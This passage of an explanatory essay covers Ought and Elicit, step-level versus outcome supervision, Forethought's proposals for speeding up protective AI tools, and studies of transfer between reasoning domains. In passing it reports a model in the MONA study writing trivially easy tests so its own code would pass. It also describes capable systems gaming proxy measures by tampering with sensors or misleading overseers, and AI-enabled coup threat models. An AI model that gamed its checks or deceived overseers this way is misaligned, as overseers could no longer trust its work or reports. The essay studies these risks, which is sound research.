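Critics also expect long chains of delegation to favour persuasive answers over correct ones. Each person passes whatever convinced them up the chain, so a mistaken but catchy argument can be passed on many times even if everyone is honest.

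Defenders reply that a system made of AI models would differ from a company because copies of one model need not compete for promotion, and because developers can teach one model a detailed working method and then copy it, whereas a company has to train every employee. Some defenders had predicted that the puzzle relay would fail because a few minutes is too short to understand another person's notes. These are good reasons not to assume that a group of AI systems would work exactly like a group of people. But they don't address the critics' main concern, which is how a system would detect that it had divided a problem badly.

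Ought found its early experiments hard to interpret. When one failed, the team could not tell whether the problwas factored cognition or an unsuitable task, and its findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task. This was one reason Ought turned to building a product, where users' needs would help it choose tasks.

The criticism weakens plans for aligning AI more than it weakens Ought's argument about reasoning support. An alignment plan that relies on dividing every problem can fail if nobody can divide one of them, whereas a research assistant is useful if it can divide some important ones. Systematic reviews are clearly among those it can divide. A question such as how strictly a government should license powerful AI models is harder to divide because its parts affect one another. The best licensing rule depends on how foreign developers would respond, and their response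 depends on the rule. Separate models could collect evidence on each part, but someone would still have to consider the parts together.

### The link with alignment

Ought thought that its two aims, supporting good reasoning and aligning AI, would converge in the long run. If developers only know how to train systems on results, AI may remain poor at any task whose results nobody can measure. Or developers may train it on a substitute measure, such as whether things seem to be going well, which a sufficiently capable system could game by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Supervising the steps a system takes would address both problems, because it does not require measuring the final result.

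The two problems share a cause, but solving one may not solve the other. A system that learns to win approval for each step may learn to make bad steps look good, but it could still give useful policy advice most of the time. In the question session, one participant worried that the models doing the individual steps might have the wrong goals. Ought answered that smaller models would be less able to scheme unnoticed and narrow tasks would be easier to test.

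That answer gets weaker as the steps get larger. Elicit's current research agents plan much of their own work, so a single step can now contain a lot of reasoning. Ought partly anticipated this in its 2022 essay, which says that a system could divide up the task itself and treats this as one more subtask to supervise. However, it is much harder to judge whether a model has divided a research question well than whether a paragraph mentions a placebo.

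Another reader of the essay doubted that systems with more parts are easier to understand. It can be hard to predict what thousands of lines of code will do, even when a person wrote every line. This reader thought it might be better to use limited human supervision to specify the desired result more carefully. That is reasonable for a task with a measurable result, but it offers little help with a 30-year forecast.

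### Reasoning as a general ability

The most direct challenge to Ought's conclusion came from a participant in the question session, who wrote that high-quality reasoning sounded like "almost the most generic-problem-solving thing someone could aim for". The participant worried that a system built to reason well could presumably plan a military robot too, but was not worried about someone putting a chess program to other uses.

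Ought replied that every tool has some use outside its main purpose but is unlikely to be as useful there as a tool made for the job. It also said that it could monitor and restrict how people used Elicit, and that misuse was an easier problem than alignment because it resembled problems people already deal with. Ought didn't rely on Elicit only giving advice, because it thought the difference between giving advice and taking action would not matter much for AI as capable as people across most tasks.

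These replies are more convincing for the product than for the method. A page that compares clinical trials is of little use to a weapons designer, and Elicit's owners can close a user's account, but they cannot restrict a published technique for dividing up problems. Ought also planned to expand Elicit from a literature review tool into one that could help with any task involving evidence, arguments, plans and decisions. As Elicit became more general, the defence that it was a specialised tool would weaken.

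How much Elicit helps a field also depends on what its search index contains. In 2022, one user told Ought that Elicit felt far more useful for general machine learning than for alignment, apparently because it did not search the forums where much alignment work appears.

### Testing step supervision in mathematics

Researchers can compare the two kinds of supervision in mathematics because they can check both the steps and the answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first broad comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using primary school problems. In the process-based condition, a model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. In the outcome-based condition, the model wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and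 a second model helped choose among them.

The two models' final answers were about equally good, with the process-trained model getting 14.8% wrong and the outcome-trained model 16.6%, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, about 4.4% from the process-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 12.4% from the outcome-trained model. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. In one example, a model had to work out how many face masks a man used in two days. It wrote that there were two days in a day and still got the right answer, 12. This might not matter to someone who only needs the number, but someone relying on a literature review also needs the reasoning to be sound.

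Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, ran a larger test at OpenAI with competition-level problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions one step at a time. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores another model's work. For each step, the reward model estimated the probability that it was correct. The score for a whole solution was the product of these probabilities:

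solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with five steps at 0.98 each scores about 0.90. If one step drops to 0.30, the score falls to about 0.28, so a single doubtful step can give an otherwise good solution a low score.

With this reward model choosing from 1,860 attempts at each problem, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues also trained a reward model that learned only whether final answers were correct, and compared the two on 234 questions from recent exams. Here each reward model chose from 100 attempts:

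| Exam | Step supervision | Answer supervision | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition maths) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The two reward models had different training data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of supervising steps. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, which came from the large step-supervised model instead of people. Step supervision still did better at every amount of data they tried.

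The experiment supports Ought's approach less directly than it appears from the numbers. The people labelling the steps could see the correct final answer. The researchers also used final answers to measure success and to choose which solutions to label, focusing on convincing wrong ones. So Lightman and colleagues showed that information about steps is valuable when answers are available, but Ought wanted to help where they are not. The researchers also trained a model to score solutions but did not use its scores to train the model that wrote them, so the experiment did not test how a model would behave after being rewarded for each step.

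### When a safer method is also more capable

Safety methods often make a model less useful, an effect known as an alignment tax. Lightman and colleagues wrote that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because it solved more problems while also rewarding reasoning that people endorsed. In its summary of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI hoped that this would encourage developers to adopt the method, but acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would extend beyond mathematics.

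That advantage is also a problem for differential capability development. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that switching from answer supervision to step supervision improved performance by about 8%, roughly as much as using eight times the computing power in pretraining. The extra training took only about 0.001% of the computing power used for pretraining, though collecting the labels was expensive. The estimate covers only mathematics, but that is one of the subjects researchers use to measure general capability, so a method with this effect is not differential in the strict sense.

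Process-based methods could still be differential in the relative sense if they helped more with questions that have no available answers. The mathematics experiments can't show whether they do, but they do show a difficulty for Ought's strategy. Most developers will ignore process-based methods that perform worse than the alternatives, but if the methods perform better on everything, developers of general models will adopt them and general capability will rise. The best case for Ought would be a method that is competitive only where outcome-based training has no answers to train on.

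### After outcome-trained reasoning models

Ought knew that training on outcomes might prevail. In its 2022 essay, it accepts that developers could "almost always do better through end-to-end training" on any single measure. Developers might start with a sensible set of steps, but each time they adjusted the whole system to improve its final score, the steps would lose some of their separate meaning. In vision and language research, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones.

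Ought hoped that process-based systems might resist changes that raised the score but left any component without a clear role. One part of the system would check for this before a change was accepted. A reader asked why the people running such a system would include that check when under pressure to improve results. Ought thought process-based systems would be easier to knock off course than outcome-based ones.

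Learning directly from outcomes has since become more successful in mathematics and other subjects with checkable answers. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) cite the work on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 as a recent example, and offer a theoretical reason why feedback on steps may be less necessary than people had assumed.

An outcome-based learner sees only a total score for each solution, but it can sometimes work out what each step contributed. Suppose a solution starts with step A or D and continues with step B or C. A then B scores 1, A then C scores 0.5, D then B scores 0.5, and D then C scores 0. If no step can have a negative value, C and D must be worth 0, and A and B must be worth 0.5 each. Jia and colleagues do this on a larger scale by finding step values whose sums best match the observed totals. They prove that, with high probability, the error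 in estimating the total score of a new way of choosing steps is at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × L / n)

H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, and L grows slowly with the number of scoring rules under consideration. C measures how much more often certain situations come up under the new way of choosing steps than in the old data. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of steps takes eight times as much to keep the error the same. The amount of data needed is substantial, but it doesn't grow exponentially as solutions get longer.

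The result relies on C being fairly small, which is plausible when many solutions pass through the same situations, as often happens in games. For a language model, the situation usually includes all the text written so far, so different solutions soon stop sharing situations and C can become very large. More importantly for Ought, the proof assumes that someone can supply the correct total score. The result weakens the case for step supervision as a more efficient way to learn mathematics, but it can't help with questions that have no such score.

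Step supervision has also become more dependent on outcomes. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), human labels are accurate but expensive and hard to collect at scale, so researchers have developed ways to estimate step scores automatically. One way is to have a model continue from a step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 15 of 20 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This gives detailed feedback without human labellers, but it only works when the answer is known, and it rewards steps that lead to success whether or not anyone understands them. It therefore lacks both advantages that Ought wanted from supervising the process.

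In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) showed that the difference can matter for safety. They had a Gemini model write tests and then write code to pass them. The model got a reward for each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning still trained it to maximise the total. It learned to write tests that were correct but so easy that almost any code would pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. Rewarding each step was not enough to prevent this, because the model could still use the first step to make the second easier.

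MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to consider only the reward for its current step:

reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful a step will be later. The model gains nothing from easy tests that help it in the next step, unless the overseer approves of them. In the programming task, a model trained this way got a lower measured reward but wrote much better code. Farquhar and colleagues also found that a model could again learn to cheat across steps if the approval depended on what happened afterwards, so they rule out scoring a step by counting its successful continuations.

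This method resembles Ought's business adviser, which imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and in principle it suits questions whose results nobody will see for years. But a model trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise, and it can still learn to mislead the overseer within a single step. An overseer who sees one proposal may also lack the background to tell whether it is the right next move in a long project. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems that people can no longer evaluate well. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 because they thought the dangers it addresses were still limited.

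Checking steps has lasted better in scaffolding, where developers don't have to choose between it and outcome-based training. A company can make a model trained on outcomes follow a visible procedure, as Elicit does when it applies the same extraction to every paper. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a similar design for questions about financial reports. While the system works, a checker examines its arithmetic and the sources of its figures without knowing the correct answer.

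Whether such checks are worth having depends partly on how much work they take. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses the example of an assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict through 12 steps of legal reasoning. Supervising its answers takes one label per case, while supervising its steps takes 12, and each label may require an expert. The extra work is easier to justify when the verdict itself is hard to check. But someone checking arithmetic or citations has something definite to look for. Developers need a way to tell a sound step from one that merely sounds convincing before they can supervise an argument about how to license powerful AI models in the same way.

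## Choosing which AI applications to speed up

A developer who can't yet supervise an argument about AI policy step by step can still choose what to build with existing models. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt at Forethought argued that people worried about catastrophes from AI should make this choice deliberately. They argued that some AI applications would help people handle the risks of AI, that modest efforts could make those applications arrive sooner, and that anyone could make such an effort without waiting for others to agree. They thought perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such applications, and that the right share could later exceed half. Cotton-Barratt had been one of the Ought board members who approved the sale to Elicit.

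### What the tools would do

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising applications by whether they help people notice a problem, agree on a response, or carry it out. Epistemic tools, such as forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with philosophical questions, help people work out what is true or likely. Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. For example, two countries might both want a treaty but not trust each other to obey it, and an AI inspector could check compliance without leaking the secrets it saw. Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger, for instance by screening for attempts to make pandemic viruses or by automating AI safety research.

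Reasoning support includes the epistemic tools and parts of the others, since negotiators and safety researchers also have to weigh evidence and compare plans.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) includes a tool that would make a good forecast as easy to get as a search result. Suppose someone asks how good British AI will be in two years. That question is too vague to score, so the system turns it into several precise ones, such as whether a British company will have a model in the top ten of a certain leaderboard on a certain date. For each question, a specialised model looks for similar past cases and starts from how often the event happened in them. It then searches for information about the current case and gives a probability. The system summarises the forecasts and explains how they might fail to capture what the user meant. It could also warn users about subjects on which its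 past forecasts were poor.

Developers can improve a forecasting system because many forecasts soon turn out right or wrong. But Forethought acknowledges that past cases give the least help with some of the questions that matter most. A tool for exploring scenarios would be harder to check. It would simulate a situation hundreds of times, with a "game master" model determining what happens after each action. Nobody could find out before 2030 whether its scenarios for 2030 were informative, and a bias in the game master would distort all of them.

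### Four ways to bring a tool forward

People can prepare training data and tests for an application before anyone builds it. A team that wants AI to catch bad decisions could collect documented mistakes, and a team that wants to automate a field of research could save the working notes and conversations behind published results. Tests help because systems can practise on them with automatic scoring and developers compete to do well on them. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs one such competition, *FutureEval* (2026), which offers developers of forecasting bots $175,000 a year in prizes and ranks major AI models on the same questions.

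How much this work advances general AI capabilities depends on what models learn from the data. Thousands of resolved questions about elections and epidemics contain little that would help someone build better AI. Working notes from AI safety researchers are riskier, because those researchers often run the same kinds of experiments as people who make models more capable.

Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) discusses training a model only on text from before a certain date and then asking it about later events, to learn which methods work for long-range forecasts. If the date were a century ago, there would be too little text, so researchers would have to generate more with AI. The paper advises against working on this, because a good way to pretrain models on generated text would be very useful for general capabilities, and other researchers have strong reasons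 to find one anyway.

A second option is to build scaffolding. Forecasting bots often use software that searches several news sources, runs a model many times and combines the answers. Many also adjust the final probabilities with a method called Platt scaling:

adjusted probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b)))

Here p is the bot's original probability, and a developer chooses a and b to fit its record on past questions. If the bot's forecasts have been too close to 50%, a might be 1.5 and b might be 0, which would raise a 70% forecast to about 78%. In Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), this adjustment improved the bots' average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. The adjustment gives the model no new knowledge or skill, so it hardly advances general AI capabilities. Software that plans and carries out searches on any subject advances them much more, as general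 planners do.

Computing power will matter more as AI systems take over research and development, because an organisation will be able to develop a tool faster by running more AI systems on it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want people to persuade AI companies and governments to reserve computing power for the most useful applications. If a company's supply is fixed, this leaves less for building general models and could even slow progress on general capabilities. The risk of speeding up general capabilities is greater with automated safety research, because a system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also run experiments on making models more capable.

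The remaining option is to help people adopt a tool, such as by improving its interface or adding the privacy protections that a cautious user needs. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main early users of forecasting tools, and points out that someone inside each organisation will have to stake their reputation on adopting one. Of the options, this work contributes the least technology to general AI, since it barely involves the model. It can still speed up general AI by adding to a model supplier's revenue or attracting investors to AI. However, Forethought notes in its appendices that talented people who build negotiation tools are not spending that time on general AI. It expects such peripheral applications to have a very small net effect on the pace of AI.

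### Whether companies would build the tools anyway

Many of the benefits would go to people who aren't customers. If an AI inspector made a treaty possible and the treaty prevented a war, millions of people would benefit, but a start-up could not charge them for it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that the market leaves gaps simply because the AI industry has more good opportunities than people and money to pursue them. They guess that outsiders could speed up the most profitable or fashionable applications by only weeks or a few months, but those that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years.

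The 2024 Forethought essay gives a technical reason to expect a shortage of AI for understanding the world, such as policy analysis and philosophy, compared with AI for building technology, such as coding and robotics. Besides having the advantage in feedback that Ought emphasised, building usually involves problems that are easier to model mathematically and divide into parts. Understanding more often requires people to combine messy information from several fields and correct for political bias. The author thinks these differences might let developers advance AI for understanding separately from AI for building, but acknowledges exceptions to all of them.

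But the market argument applies more to some tools than others. Businesses have many reasons to want better forecasts and negotiation tools. Drug companies already pay Elicit to review evidence, so another donor-funded tool for reviewing clinical trials might change little. The 2024 essay gives software that finds and combines medical trials as an example of a project that isn't ambitious enough, because even automating that task perfectly would do little to speed up strategic work.

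If companies neglect a tool because few people want it, donors can make it available much sooner and still find few users. This could happen with AI forecasting, since most organisations have never adopted the methods that skilled human forecasters use. The essay suggests that professions may be slow to change their habits, but that AI forecasting will probably spread more easily than those methods, partly because people already expect to measure AI with numbers.

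Donors can also displace commercial work. If a charity builds a negotiation tool, a company that was about to build one may do something else, and the application may return to its original schedule. Forethought thinks this adjustment could take a year or two, which might be long enough to matter. It recommends concentrating on applications that companies have little financial incentive to build and on work that AI won't soon make cheap, such as studies with human participants.

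### How long a head start lasts

A new model can make a tool pointless by doing the same job without it. Forethought's appendices mention earlier translation software, which deep learning replaced. They therefore favour curated datasets, which many generations of models can use, over scaffolding for a particular model. The 2024 essay warns against relying on hand-built human knowledge, because methods that use more computing power tend to overtake it. It recommends projects such as having AI write forecasting questions and look up the answers, which produces more training data as computing power gets cheaper.

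Metaculus has measured how much scaffolding improves forecasting bots. Its peer score compares a forecaster's accuracy with that of others on the same questions. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots with scaffolding beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Plain bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so the scaffolding was worth about 6 to 12 months of progress, and Metaculus estimates around nine. That estimate is probably a little high, because the top five bots in a tournament probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

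A scaffold tied to one model would stay ahead of newer, unscaffolded models for roughly nine months. If developers can put each new model into the same scaffold, the lead may last much longer. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* assumes the lead will last in this way when it adds nine months to the trend in unscaffolded models to estimate how well the best systems could forecast in July 2026.

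So far, new models have not made forecasting scaffolds useless. In the early tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and a plain bot using OpenAI's o1 came first in early 2025. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's plain bots reached the top ten. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of ten professional forecasters, compared with a gap of about 20 points a year earlier. Over 99 questions, the 1.25-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance, but nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

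The autumn survey of bot developers also suggests that small teams can bring an application forward with modest effort. Some of the ten best bots took less than 40 hours to build, and development time had almost no correlation with score. But if a hobbyist can build a leading bot in a week, someone else could build a similar one soon afterwards, so any single bot may have little counterfactual effect.

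Building tools will get easier still as AI writes more of the software. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone with enough computing power will be able to make strong epistemic tools quickly. The hard parts will then be getting people to trust the right tools and telling good answers from bad ones when nobody can check them. Recording how experts discuss a hard problem will still take as long as the discussion, so a collection of these records begun early will keep its value better than an app that AI could soon recreate.

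### Why the order of arrival could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect AI to progress so fast that even a lead of a few months could determine whether a protective ability arrives before the danger it protects against.

*AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) explains how the order in which AI automates different kinds of AI research could affect the safety tax, which is the investment developers need to make to keep a technology safe at a given level of power. The tax rises if AI automates capabilities research before safety research, because safety researchers then have more to keep up with, and it falls if safety research is automated first.

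A simplified example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose AI stays safe as long as developers produce one unit of safety work for every four units of capabilities work. If both kinds of researcher are equally productive, 20% of them have to work on safety. If AI then makes capabilities researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers only twice as productive, the share needed on safety rises to about 56%. If the gains are reversed, it falls to about 5%. A company might accept 5% but refuse to move more than half its researchers to safety.

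Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman, because AI may then be far better than people at some kinds of research but not at others. Capabilities research could well be automated first, since it is easier to score. Coordination tools could help by making it easier for competing companies to agree to accept a high tax. Cotton-Barratt holds these views tentatively. In a reply, Will Aldred estimated that without a special effort by developers, even a superintelligent AI that did what people intended would have only a 30% or 40% chance of being good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophe. If Aldred is right, some of the help people most need from AI will arrive late by default.

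The model shows that order could matter, but not that a particular tool would arrive in time. People also have to be using the tool when the danger appears. If a ministry takes a year to approve new software, finishing the software three months early helps only if approval also starts three months early. Work on adoption is therefore more important than its modest technical content suggests.

### Careless and hostile users

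Forethought calls its approach a form of defensive acceleration, or def/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect society. Its version covers only AI and concentrates on existential risks. Speeding up a useful application requires only someone willing to build it, whereas slowing a dangerous one usually requires many people to agree, because another company can replace one that stops. People with very different priorities can also support work on useful applications. However, someone with poor judgement can also build an application without others' agreement, and once a protective tool exists, other people can use it for new purposes.

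Coordination tools are the clearest example of AI applications that can be used for good or harm. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system in which each party has an automated negotiator. A neutral mediator receives confidential information from all sides and looks for a deal they would all accept. Governments could use this system to end a dispute, but companies could use it to fix prices, and military officers could use it to plan a coup. Forethought therefore supports only carefully chosen versions of these tools, and says it doesn't yet know which versions are best.

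Forecasting tools can also help someone plan a fraud or outmanoeuvre a rival. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing power, the richest users will have the best ones. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that officials or AI company staff with exclusive access to superhuman strategic planning and persuasion could use them to seize power. It recommends sharing advanced systems among several groups. Wide access would reduce any one group's advantage, but also give the tools to more people who might misuse them. Forethought's best guess is that strategic tools would do more good than harm if many people had them, but it says people should revisit this judgement.

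Careless users can cause trouble by trusting a forecasting system on questions where it has no record of success, or by continuing to use a mediocre fact-checker because everyone else does. The danger is greater on questions whose answers can't be checked, where a developer who trains a system on users' approval may end up with one that is persuasive but wrong. The same problem affects attempts to train models in conceptual reasoning. Forethought recommends tools that outsiders can audit. Audits would help expose bias but would not stop someone from using an accurate tool for a bad purpose.

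### From proposal to practice

Several organisations have started to fund this work. In 2025, fellows on the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* spent 12 weeks building pilot versions of epistemic and coordination tools, with stipends of $25,000 to $50,000. Several of these projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* invited work on open-source research assistants and automated forecasting.

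Funding has been less steady at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had supported Ought. Its *Request for Proposals* sought projects on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning until 7 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, the organisation announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of the proposals than planned. Tools that the market neglects may depend on a few donors, so if one of them changes its priorities, some of the head start can be lost.

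Governments could do much more, and they could also restrict dangerous work. Most proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier development, often by covering every training run above a set threshold of computation. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a 2026 work-in-progress note, proposes a narrower monopoly, limited to training runs that are above the threshold and also aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The author singles out AI research because automating it could make every other ability advance too fast for people to respond.

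Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product once someone has made it) to encourage the most helpful ones, such as models for forecasting, policy analysis and ethical deliberation. The author hopes these models will become superhuman in their areas before more dangerous systems exist. Companies might resist this plan less than a complete ban, and countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use the helpful systems.

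The author thinks governments could enforce the rule because few companies can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models during training and work inside the companies. A reader objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. The author replied, in effect, that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. But people who commit fraud usually know they are deceiving someone, whereas a company could cross this line just by improving its coding assistant. Coding is also a large market for AI, so a strict rule would cost companies more than the note suggests, while a loose one would allow much of the ability it is meant to restrict.

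The note also acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model into a forbidden one. If a model that is excellent at policy analysis needs only a little more training to become an excellent AI researcher, restricting what companies train it to do would not delay automated AI research for long.

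## Does training in one kind of reasoning improve others?

There is little point in training models for policy analysis but not for AI research if a gain in one ability soon shows up in the other. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Correlations between benchmarks can't establish how often transfer happens. Since early 2025, researchers have studied it directly by training copies of openly available models on one subject and testing them on others.

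Work on reasoning support can improve general AI through its data, its techniques or its scaffolding. Training a model on the data can make it better at subjects the data doesn't cover. Other developers can reuse a technique, such as a way of scoring answers, with their own data. Prompts and scaffolding don't change a model's weights, so they improve only the systems that include them, though anyone who sees how they work can copy them.

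### Logic puzzles and competition maths

In one of the first of these experiments, Xie, Gao and colleagues (*Logic-RL*, 2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles. The model came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, which most later experiments also used. In the puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true. Knaves always lie, so Zoey must be the knave.

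Xie and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.5, and another point depended on using the required format. The model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. Its scores also rose by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the AMC, two American maths competitions, although it had not trained on any maths. These gains are relative, so a model whose score rose by 125% could have gone from 8% to 18% and still be failing most problems.

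*LogicPuzzleRL* (2025) reports an average gain of 8.22% in maths after training on several kinds of logic game. Scores rose most on moderately hard problems. On the easiest and hardest problems, they rose very little or fell slightly, perhaps because easy problems need routine calculation and the hardest need specialised tricks, neither of which logic games teach.

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four subjects more evenly. They trained each copy of a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one subject and tested it on all four. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

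| Trained on | Maths | Science | Knights and knaves | Other puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Knights and knaves | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved maths almost as much as training on maths problems did, but training on maths problems did little for either kind of puzzle. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already absorbed a lot of maths in pretraining, so almost any practice at reasoning brought it out. The science test, GPQA, gives four possible answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on maths it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, so that gain is poor evidence of better scientific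 reasoning.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide across six subjects in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The models improved at maths, programming and science when trained on other subjects. They mostly needed direct training to improve at logic, questions about tables, and predicting what a program will do without running it. The pattern was much the same at both sizes. The paper also attributes it to what the models' pretraining data contained.

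If this explanation is right, transfer into maths may matter less than it seems. Much of the gain would come from drawing out an ability that developers of general models already draw out with their own maths problems, so a dataset of logic puzzles would improve their models' logic but add little to their maths.

### Imitation, reinforcement and the starting model

The training method also affects how far gains spread. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on the same 47,000 or so maths problems. One copy learned by imitation, reproducing correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement, with only the correct answers to score it. These are some of their results, in per cent:

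| Test | Before | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at maths, but imitation badly damaged several other skills. Huan and colleagues summarised the spread of gains with an index:

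transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain on maths tests)

Most of the apparently very strong transfer to other kinds of reasoning after reinforcement learning (an index of about 80) comes from one planning test, where the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score after maths training, 66.1%, but a much higher starting score for the same model, 54.3%. With that starting score, the index would drop to about 14. The gains in science and programming would remain, but they are far smaller than the gain in maths.

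Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier experiments had stopped imitation training too soon. They reproduced the weak transfer with one pass through about 20,000 maths solutions, then continued for eight passes. Performance on several other subjects fell at first, then rose above where it started. Programming scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% and science scores from 44.1% to 63.3%. Less capable models gained little from the same data and mostly learned to write longer answers. The training also made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

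The gains seem to have come largely from the long reasoning in the solutions and less from the maths. When Ren, Wang and colleagues used solutions to a simple game of combining numbers to reach a target, with the reasoning left in, the science score rose to 53.0%. Varied maths solutions with the long reasoning removed raised it only to 48.3%. They also tried programming solutions, and found that maths and programming data each helped their own subject most but still produced much of the same improvement in the other. Programming data improved competition maths 89% as much as maths data did, while maths data improved programming only 60% as much as programming data did.

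Whether training in one kind of reasoning helps or harms others can depend on the starting model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model and Gemma, an open model from Google, on the same maths problems. Qwen got better at science and planning but worse at using software tools. Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning, but its tool-use score rose from 43.3% to 52.6%. Gemma had already been trained as an assistant and this version of Qwen had not, so the difference may come from the stage of training as well as the model family.

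Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how this could happen. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by an attempt to carry it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked in training more likely, and this preference carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. With a single training problem, it works like this:

new weight of a strategy = old weight × (its change in training)^overlap

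Overlap is 0 if the model represents the two problems as unrelated and about 1 if it represents them as nearly alike. Suppose that training raises calculating from 50% to 80% of attempts and lowers looking for precedents from 50% to 20%, so their shares change by factors of 1.6 and 0.4. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, the model calculated 40% of the time before training and looked for precedents 60% of the time. The new weights are 0.4 × 1.6^0.5 = 0.51 for calculating and 0.6 × 0.4^0.5 = 0.38 for looking for precedents. Dividing 0.38 by the sum of the weights shows that the model now looks for precedents only 43% of the time. If the problem calls for precedents, training has made the model worse at it without removing any knowledge.

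Qwen's answers partly fit this simplified model. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after maths training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original, so training also brought out some strategies that had been rare or absent.

### When specialising does harm

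Specialised training can severely hurt other skills. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same game of combining numbers. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 70.1% to 23.8%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that, compared with unfiltered data, harder maths data raised AIME scores by 5.9 points but lowered HumanEval scores by 9.2.

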